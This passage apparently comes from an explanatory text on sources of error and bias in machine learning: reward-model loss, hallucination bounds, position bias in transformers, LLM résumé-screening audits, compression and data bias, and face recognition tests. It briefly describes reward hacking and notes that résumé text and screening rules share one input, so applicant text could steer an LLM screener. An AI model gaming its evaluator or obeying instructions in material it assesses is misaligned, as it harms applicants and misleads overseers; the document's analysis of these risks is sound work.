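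Even when a suitable linear reward exists, ordinary training may not find it. In a 2024 result that Nasipuri and colleagues build on, Ge, Halpern and colleagues assumed that a linear reward could produce each individual rater's ranking. They proved that minimizing the usual reward-model loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can still violate both principles. The trained reward may then give the lower score to a response that everyone prefers. A voting-based rule avoids this under the same assumption, so the architecture can express a better reward. The bad compromise comes from the loss, as it did with squared error in the two-group example.

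Adjusting individual scores does not help with responses that nobody has rated yet, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a method that penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a real dataset, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than one trained in the usual way. This gain is modest, and the limits of the features remain. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that adding powers and products of the features, up to a fixed degree, does not guarantee the two principles either.

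### Comparing two responses directly

Another option is to drop the single score. A general preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can give all three comparisons in a cycle a probability of two thirds. Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback uses such a model to train a language model to produce responses that people prefer to an opponent's. In the example with three equal camps, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution mixes several responses unless a majority prefers one response to every other.

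This solves the problem of expressing cycles, but the extra freedom has a cost. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare the two approaches in a simple case with K responses and n annotations for every pair. They assume that a scalar reward really does describe the raters. An estimator that uses this fact can combine all K − 1 comparisons involving a response to work out its score. One that allows any pattern of preferences must estimate each pair from its own n annotations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any predicted preference is at most

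√( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n )

for the general estimator and

√( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK² )

for the scalar one. The first bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 responses, 100 annotations per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04, and the general estimator would need about 37 times as many annotations to bring its bound down to the other's.

The largest error matters because of reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce whatever the evaluator overvalues, so the evaluator's worst mistakes can matter more than its average error. Formenti and colleagues describe their argument as heuristic, and it probably overstates the scalar estimator's advantage. What a neural preference model learns from one comparison also affects its predictions for similar ones. The argument further favours the scalar estimator by assuming that a scalar reward is correct.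 If the raters' preferences contain strong cycles, more annotations will make the scalar scores more precise without making them right. In the experiments, five general preference models voting together chose the wrong response, as judged by another language model, in 24.3% of 37,614 new comparisons. That error rate leaves many mistakes for training to exploit, but it doesn't show whether scalar rewards would do better.

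A developer could first fit a scalar reward and check whether its errors form cycles that persist with new raters. If they do, the general model is probably worth using. If the errors look like noise, a general model would mainly add more sources of error.

### Language models that must make errors

The same question arises for models that generate text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model from too limited a class must produce errors, even after training on data that contain none. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. The test examples are half valid texts from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. A model that accepts many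 errors in this test must also be likely to generate them. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often training texts and the model's own texts get a probability above 1/E.

Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any parameter setting, with any threshold, can achieve. Putting opt into the inequality gives a bound for the whole architecture. Since opt does not depend on the number of training texts, a larger corpus cannot lower it.

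The clearest case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give it the beginnings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", to be completed with "her mind" or "his mind". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. If it writes "her mind" with probability h, it is wrong with probability 1 − h after the first beginning and h after the second, which averages one half for any h. In the earlier proofs, the conditions on the scores contradicted one another, whereas here the architecture gives the same output for two inputs that need different ones, which is often the easier defect to look for.

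The general bound rests on several assumptions. The training data must contain no errors, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to make the model err more. The set of plausible texts must be finite. V/E must be small, which is reasonable for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, but not for true/false questions. The model must also be roughly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining ensures this, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, but a very limited architecture may be unable to make that adjustment. A separate theorem, for questions with exactly one right answer among C choices, has no calibration term. It puts the error rate at 2(1 − 1/C) × opt or higher, which gives a lower bound of one half for the trigram model.

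Some false statements come from gaps in the training data rather than from the architecture. In the simplified setting that Kalai and colleagues analyse, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No architecture can work out an arbitrary date that it has never seen. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) follow Bottou and Bousquet in calling error due to the architecture "approximation error" and error due to limited data "estimation error". Bounds on estimation error can weaken as the corpus grows. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, and that they needed a further assumption about how probable different facts are to remove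 this dependence.

A model can always avoid errors by saying that it doesn't know, which is one objection to the whole result. Kalai and colleagues agree, and describe a program with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise declines. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound therefore applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more cautious. But caution doesn't make the target expressible. A trigram model that declined to finish both sentences would make no errors, but it still couldn't finish either one correctly. To decline only when necessary, a model also needs some measure of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have one, at least for multiple-choice and true/false questions.

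The same work describes a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. This conflicts with Kalai and colleagues partly because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any departure from the ground truth. Like the limits that hold for any predictor, their theorem gives an engineer no reason to replace one architecture with another, because it applies to every language model.

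It is much harder to prove that a modern network cannot express a target. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute this to a poor model, pointing out that the network receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base network as V3, so the architecture could produce the right answer once the model had learned to take intermediate steps, even though the chunks made counting harder. Position bias, a model's tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the input, may likewise come from an architecture that could treat every position equally but does not easily learn to.

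## Finding what the architecture makes harder to learn

Sometimes an architecture can express the target, but training on ordinary data for an ordinary length of time usually doesn't reach it. In the job screen's equation, the architecture gap is then zero or nearly zero, and the shortfall appears in the training gap. The architecture may still be a cause, because a different one might have reached the target with the same data and loss function. Researchers call this influence an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data as well or nearly as well.

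An engineer needs to know whether a target is impossible to learn or only difficult, because better data or longer training might make a difficult one learnable. For large networks, most of the evidence comes from changing one part of a system and seeing what happens. Position bias in transformers is a well-studied case.

### How the ends of a text gain influence

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through its layers. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. Most language models use causal masking, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The mask prevents the model from using the next token while it learns to predict that token.

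Suppose an untrained network processes a text of three tokens, and in each layer every token averages equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's output is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the first layer's outputs, and the second token's output is already half made up of the first token, so the last token's output becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token's share grows with each layer because every later token's output already contains some of it.

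Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. If every layer gives equal weight to the unchanged input and to the average, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token now has the most influence and the middle one the least.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the same pattern for long texts. Let x be a token's relative position, from just above 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence of position x on the final token is

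(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Influence averages 1 over the whole text, so a value of 1 means an equal share. With one layer, every position has a value of 1. With three layers, the influence is about 10.6 at x = 0.01, 0.24 at x = 0.5 and zero at the end. The first tenth of the text has about 60% of the influence, and the second half has about 3%.

With residual connections, the formula becomes a weighted sum of such terms, one for each number of layers in which averaging might occur, plus a spike at the final token that represents information passing through every layer unchanged. The spike has size (1 − α)^H, where α is the weight on the average and 1 − α is the weight on the unchanged input.

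Chowdhury tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers. For a text of 2,048 tokens, he measured how much a slight change at each position would alter the network's final state. In an untrained copy with random parameters, the positions ranked almost exactly as the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the component that encodes the distance between tokens made hardly any difference. The largest influence in the untrained copy was about 100 times the smallest. In the pretrained model, averaged over 200 texts, the ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had deepened the dip in influence at the middle positions.

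Chowdhury calls the middle of the text a "dead zone" of order 1/(H−1)!, which for 24 layers is about 4 × 10^−23. A measured ratio of 100 is far less extreme, because residual connections let much of the middle skip most of the averaging. He does not claim that the bias is insurmountable, or that his measure directly shows how accurately a model retrieves information. A model might need only a faint trace of a fact to use it.

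The deeper valley after training may not come from the architecture alone either, since the training text may also reward attention to openings and recent words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both causes in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They prove that in a network with causal attention, no residual connections and parameters within certain bounds, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. They also trained small networks to find which of eight items in a list matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks still did better with earlier items. But accuracy was high at both ends and low in the middle only when the training examples had put the match first or last.

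Since the proof leaves out residual connections, it cannot account for the influence of the final tokens in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include these connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. For each layer of ten trained language models, they measured how much attention contributed relative to the unchanged input, and used this to predict the influence of every position. The distance between predicted and measured influence ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, where all the influence is at the wrong end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, it averaged 0.09, against 0.62 for the version without residual connections. Because the weights come from trained models, these results do not show how much of the pattern would exist without training. Chowdhury's untrained network is better evidence of that. Herasimchyk and colleagues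 leave the link between influence and retrieval failures to future work.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of candidates

Position bias makes a model less accurate at looking up facts. If the model is ranking people, the bias also conflicts with what nearly everyone wants from the ranking, since being listed first doesn't make someone more deserving of a job.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models chose the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions across 70 professions. Only one model preferred the second. The CVs were closely matched, so many of these choices may have been near-ties.

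Order can affect a model's choice even when the options aren't nearly tied. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote résumés for 14 jobs, then made weaker versions by removing evidence of required qualifications, such as a software engineer's experience with databases, and stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications. All four models they tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time, although they could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

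These results point in opposite directions, perhaps partly because of the quality of the candidates. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three older models tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. The models showed the same pattern with wall colours for a child's room. The study used options of similar quality whose ranking already varied with the order, so its results probably overstate how often order would decide between two applicants picked at random.

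Yin and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options only breaks ties or overrides real preferences. In their illustration, a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. The first option always wins, so the model appears indifferent when both orders are tried. Adding random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value makes b win 37.5% of the time when it is second and 87.5% when it is first. The average across the two orders is 62.5%, which reveals the preference for b. The researchers produced such noise by raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random. In eight of twelve tests with colours, this revealed a preference that the order had hidden. A firm that asks in both orders and counts the wins may therefore treat a better candidate and a worse one as equals.

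Newer models may be less affected. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places on average. This small effect was comparable to or larger than any effect of race or gender they found in the same rankings, though the data could not establish that it was larger. The study measured ranks rather than choices between two candidates, so its figure is not directly comparable with Rozado's.

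Some developers design around the bias. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many résumé recommenders do better when the matching résumé is near the front, and describes a preliminary ranking that puts likely matches there. This can raise average accuracy, but it further disadvantages any good candidate the preliminary ranking misses.

Position bias can be mistaken for independent judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had 20 language model configurations decide legal disputes after reading an argument for each side. A model whose verdict does not depend on the quality of the arguments might be relying on its own sound analysis, or it might be choosing by position or at random. The study found evidence that at least some models resist persuasion because they cannot tell strong arguments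 from weak ones.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) provides some counter-evidence from a law-school admission test. It reports no position bias in eight models when researchers shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions. But shuffling still changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models, and on 25% to 30% for small ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the gains and losses balanced out. That may be good enough for an exam score, but in decisions about applicants, balanced errors can still mean that one person is rejected and another accepted because of the order of the choices.

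Causal masking and residual connections do not explain all of this. In a typical prompt, both résumés appear somewhere between the job description and the end of the text, so the theory is little help in predicting which one the model will prefer. Yin and colleagues distinguish a preference for certain positions in a list from the attention effects that the theory describes. A model can also learn a position preference from its data, for instance if the right answer in training is always option A. Testing whether the architecture is responsible requires changing it while keeping the data the same.

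### Changing the mask and keeping the data

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, did this for models that choose from a list of options. They trained a network with 1.7 billion parameters on about 890,000 examples, with the correct options spread evenly over all positions. On seven test sets, its accuracy averaged 67.9% across different orders of the options, but it got only 57.5% of the questions right in every order they tried.

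More varied data hardly helped. Training for four passes, with the options in a new order each time, reduced the drop only to 9.5 points. Liu and colleagues also tried to correct for a fixed preference for each position, but one correction made no difference and another increased the drop to 12.5 points. These results suggest that the network did not consistently favour any one position, such as the first, and that the effect of order depended on the question. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the favoured position changes with the quality of the candidates.

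Liu and colleagues then changed the attention mask so that each option could attend to the question but not to the other options. They also numbered the tokens of every option from the same starting point, so the network could not tell which option came first. A final token still attended to all the options and compared them. Trained on the same data, this network was right 67.9% of the time regardless of the order. Applying the new mask to the original network without retraining also removed the effect of order, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

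So the loss function was not at fault, and the balanced examples could stay. The original network had started from a pretrained model that may already have had position biases, but the new mask removed their effect too. Training can push attention weights arbitrarily close to zero, though never exactly to zero, so in principle the original network could have learned to almost ignore the other options while reading each one. It is therefore more plausible that the original architecture made a consistent verdict hard to learn than that it made one impossible, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

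The tests used exam questions, customer requests and steps in web tasks, not job applicants. The same mask should also make a model's verdicts on applicants consistent whatever order they appear in, because this effect follows from how the mask is built. The verdicts could still be wrong, since a model can prefer the worse candidate in every order.

### Design choices that cost some groups more than others

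Any applicant might be listed in the wrong place, but some design choices regularly do more harm to particular groups. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Her examples of such choices include compression, training length and privacy protections.

Developers compress a trained network so that it needs less computing power to run, either by deleting parameters (pruning) or by storing them less precisely (quantisation). The classifier for the training programme shows how this can hurt a minority. In that example, a feature predicts success in group A and failure in group B. The classifier's score was a + b × feature + c × group + d × feature × group, and it classified everyone correctly. An engineer can delete the constant a without introducing errors, because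 with b = 1, c = 1 and d = −2, everyone who will succeed still scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Deleting a second parameter does reduce accuracy. Deleting either c or d makes the classifier misjudge half of group B again, though it remains 95% accurate overall. Deleting b instead makes it misjudge half of group A, and overall accuracy is only 55%. An engineer who looks only at overall accuracy will therefore delete c or d, and the errors will fall on group B.

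Training length can have a similar effect. A group that makes up a tenth of the examples contributes only a tenth of the average loss, so its patterns tend to have less effect on each training step and the network may learn them late. If a developer stops early to save money, the loss may look good while the network still gets most of the rarer cases wrong. Some privacy methods add random noise during training and limit how much any one record can change the parameters, so that nobody can work out from the model whose records it was trained on. This noise hides more of a small group's pattern than of a large one's. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that such training reduced accuracy most for groups already under-represented.

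These are partly data problems, because the harm depends on the groups being unequal in size. If groups A and B were equally large, deleting any one of b, c and d would leave the classifier correct for 75% of applicants, so sacrificing group B would have no advantage in overall accuracy. But the data were just as unbalanced before compression, when the classifier made no mistakes. The imbalance and the compression cause the harm together, and an engineer can prevent it by changing either one. Hooker's point is largely the practical one that a better design choice can be much less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

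Later work on language models supports her. Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, found that quantisation did the most damage in languages that do not use the Latin script. Automatic tests also understated the harm. In Japanese, they showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human judges rating answers to realistic requests reported a 16% drop. A developer who checked only the automatic scores might have released the compressed model without noticing how much worse it had become.

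The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can put some languages at a disadvantage before training begins. Developers usually set it in advance, so it counts here as part of the architecture. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) compared translations of the same text and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Large differences remained even in tokenisers designed for many languages.

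If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, its speakers pay three times as much for the same document when the price is per token, and only a third as much of their text fits within the model's limit. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the network also has about nine times as many pairs to handle. Splitting a word into more pieces loses no information, so the network can still express the right answer unless a necessary part of the document no longer fits.

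### Instructions and documents in one sequence

The firm's first job screen stores its rule in the parameters, and applicants can only tick boxes, so the rule stays separate from their input. In a screen built on a language model, the screening rules and the résumés may both reach the model as natural language, as Roy and colleagues point out. The model then processes them as one sequence of tokens, and the standard attention mechanism doesn't mark which tokens are instructions and which are material to be read. The model has to learn in training which text to follow and which only to assess, and this may not work in every case. Roy and colleagues found that models were better at treating the two differently when each passage had a clear source label and explicit rules stated who could change the screening criteria, though the size of the improvement varied between models. In their design,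 the surrounding software still checks who a user is and enforces permissions on whatever happens after the model's assessment.

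## Examining records and samples for inherited bias

A network that can express the target and learns it easily will still do the wrong thing if its examples are biased. Training makes a model match its examples, so a better learner copies the bias more exactly. In the job screen, inherited bias caused the data gap, the largest of the three gaps at the end of training.

### Why a correct loss copies the records

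Models that predict a yes or a no usually train on log loss. If the model gives the label 1 a probability of q, its loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when the label is 0. Suppose that among applicants with identical details, a share p have the label 1. The average loss for these applicants is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest when q equals p. The best-trained model therefore outputs the frequency in its data. Log loss passes the ideal-data test because this is the desired output when the labels are correct.

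Suppose past recruiters hired 60% of the qualified applicants from group A and 40% of the equally qualified applicants from group B. The model with the lowest loss gives group A a score of 0.6 and group B a score of 0.4. If the groups are equally large, its average loss is 0.673. A model that gave everyone 0.5 would treat the groups alike, but its loss would be 0.693, so training favors the unequal scores. More records of the same kind would only make those two scores more precise.

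If the firm hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires all the qualified applicants from group A and none from group B. This widens the recruiters' gap from 20 percentage points to 100. The increase comes from the cut-off, which plays no part in training. A lottery that used each applicant's score as their chance of being hired would have kept the gap at 20 points.

Removing the group from the model's inputs may not help much. Suppose a phrase appears on 80% of the résumés from group A and 20% of those from group B. A model given the phrase but not the group assigns applicants with the phrase a score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56, and the others 0.44. With the same cut-off, the firm hires 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap is now 60 points, three times what it was under the recruiters.

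### Unfair decisions in the past

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' résumés. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the tool gave candidates one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the programs learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company knew that the tool treated men and women differently when rating candidates for technical jobs.

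According to extracts from the Reuters report posted on the blog Super Punch (2018), the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Like the phrase in the example, ordinary verbs can stand in for a person's sex. Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had identified, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. Bias may not have been the only reason for ending the project, since Arab News (2018) reported that the tool was returning results almost at random.

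The shortage of women's résumés doesn't explain the penalty by itself. If Amazon had hired equally qualified men and women at the same rate, a model trained on log loss to predict hiring would not have reduced its loss by marking down "women's". Either the past decisions favoured men, or the tool learned to score résumés higher when they resembled those of a mostly male group. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what each training label recorded.

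Someone who suspects that past decisions were unfair can find out who made them and compare the outcomes of applicants with the same qualifications. It also helps to have new reviewers judge a sample of the old applications with names and similar clues removed. If their judgements differ from the records mainly for one group, the records are probably biased, though the original recruiters may have learned something relevant at interview that they didn't record.

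### Groups missing from the sample

If a group is absent from the training distribution, predictions about it do not affect the loss, so the model's behaviour towards that group depends on what it learned from everyone else. A few examples of the group help only slightly. If half the qualified people in each group succeed, a success rate estimated from 10,000 records is typically within about half a percentage point of the true rate, while one estimated from 25 records is typically off by about 10 points. The error from a small sample can go in either direction, unlike the error from unfair decisions.

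The road-repair app Street Bump shows how data can leave out a group without anyone intending it. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how the app detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to the system that allocated repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they had more reported bumps. An investigator who checked only the reports would have found nothing wrong with them. To find the bias, the investigator would have had to compare the reports with a survey of the roads.

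Face recognition is the best-known case. *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested three commercial facial analysis products. According to Stinson, facial recognition algorithms were an order of magnitude less accurate at determining the gender of Black women than of White men, and the usual explanation is that the training photographs contained too few Black and female faces.

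More recent government tests concern a different task, searching a database for a face. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested the algorithm then used in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the database returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

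| People searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their exact figure is uncertain, but the difference from Black men was statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, and less often for Black people (87%) than for White (91%) or Asian people (98%). The threshold therefore mattered as much as the algorithm. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces argued successfully against a measure that had reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer possible suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias,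 according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares many algorithms on one database. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST warns that these rates depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database, because each additional person adds a chance of a false match. The database had 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to those numbers, the imbalance accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves most of the 200-fold difference unexplained.

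Neither test shows that missing training photographs caused the errors, because neither covered how the algorithms were trained. Image quality can also contribute, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that failures to match two pictures of the same person depend strongly on it. To test whether the training data was a cause, an investigator would have to count the faces from each group in it, then add more from the under-represented groups and retrain the same network.

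In 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a White man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs, most of which showed White people. He predicted the result of just such an experiment, saying that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson replies that bias can also enter through the choice of problem, the design of the algorithm and the way people use it. LeCun's prediction is compatible with this. If the system makes everyone look like whichever group is the majority in its training data, then its design, like the cut-off in the hiring example, turns that majority into a uniform output.

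### Labels that are less accurate for one group

A sample can include everyone and still mislead if its labels are less accurate for some people. Suppose a disease affects 20% of each of two groups, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. The records then show rates of 18% and 12%, and a model trained on them with log loss learns to predict those rates. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal referrals and delayed diagnoses among the patterns that algorithms can learn from medical records. The health-cost algorithm had a related fault, because the same spending indicated more illness in Black patients.

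This fault is easy to miss because the usual check uses the same labels. An auditor who compares the model's predictions with the recorded diagnoses finds that they match, at 18% for one group and 12% for the other, and concludes that the model is accurate for both. The fault shows only when someone measures the disease another way, such as by giving the same blood test to a random sample from each group. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the results whether doctors overlooked symptoms or patients had less access to doctors.

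Language models have a similar problem when other models supply the labels. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. A language model trained on those scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even if the people who supplied the original comparisons had no objection to it. The paper also cites Deas and colleagues, who studied the automatic filters that developers use to remove poor or offensive text. The filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American English, which made up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Inaccurate labels at one stage can therefore leave a group out of the sample at the next.

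### Decisions that produce the next records

Some systems help create the data they later learn from. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol, and officers record more offences where they patrol. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but 60 of the last 100 recorded offences come from the first because the police patrolled it more. If the police divide their patrols 60 to 40 and the recorded offences follow the patrols, the next 100 records will also split 60 to 40, so collecting more records this way will never correct the error.

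The first district's share of the records grows if the police send every patrol to the district with the higher forecast and nobody records offences elsewhere. After another 100 records, the first district has 80% of the total, and after 100 more it has 87%. A model that outputs these shares has an average log loss of 0.673 at the start, then 0.500, then 0.393. The loss falls as the forecast moves further from the true share of 50%.

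In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that drug use was roughly equal. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted more and more crime in the areas it had already chosen. The simulation shows that this feedback can happen under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't measure how strong the feedback has been in any particular city.

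An investigator can look for such feedback by comparing records that depend on patrols with information that doesn't, such as surveys of victims. If recorded crime rises after patrols increase but the surveys stay flat, that is a warning sign. An investigator can't tell from police records alone whether crime rose or detection improved. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen places would help, because the software wouldn't influence the data from those patrols. A hiring firm has the same difficulty, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

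### Audits of language models that judge applicants

Human supervisors can't be relied on to notice a biased hiring system. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people select applicants with the help of algorithmic scores. About 60% of those who received biased scores did not notice the bias when asked. Researchers therefore use paired audits, which change the details that signal an applicant's identity and keep the qualifications the same.

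Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models whether to call back applicants for real job postings. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked them for salary estimates, suitable jobs and short written assessments. Two studies cited earlier for their results on candidate order, by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Roy and colleagues, also varied applicants' names.

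| Audit | What varied | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | 14 models; 24,024 Black–White pairs for each | Callback gaps from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording | 5 models; 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions |
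| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | 5 models; 40,726 requests on jobs, loans and emergency care | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Roy and colleagues | Names, including Indian surnames linked to caste | 4 models; 210 résumés | Little or no bias |

In Gao and colleagues' audit, only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names. Its gap of 2.12 points was close to that of human recruiters. When researchers sent large US firms about 83,000 made-up applications, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 points less often, or 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

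The older result looks like inherited bias, but the later ones don't, because copying recruiters who prefer White names would not produce a preference for Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that later rounds of training overcorrected the original bias. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their data, architecture and size, so the audit can't confirm that explanation.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, called back only one of the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. If the two numbers had been equal, the measured gap would have been zero, even though changing the name would still have changed the decision in thousands of pairs. Comparing two names from the same group would show how many of these changes have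 nothing to do with race.

Keita and colleagues found a disadvantage for women where Gao and colleagues mostly found an advantage. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, and a model could easily favor women for interviews and still predict lower pay for them. The wording also mattered, because the male versions in the main test described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic". When 300 résumés had the same descriptions in both versions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

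An audit that finds no bias is informative only if its method could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting biases of known size in rankings of emergency patients. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With additional data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. They could not rule out penalties of 0.132 places for loans or 0.232 for emergency care. In the ratings, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after correction.

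The test conditions may also be too simple. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. A firm should therefore audit the exact model, prompt and decision rule it plans to use.

### Audits of how models judge dialects

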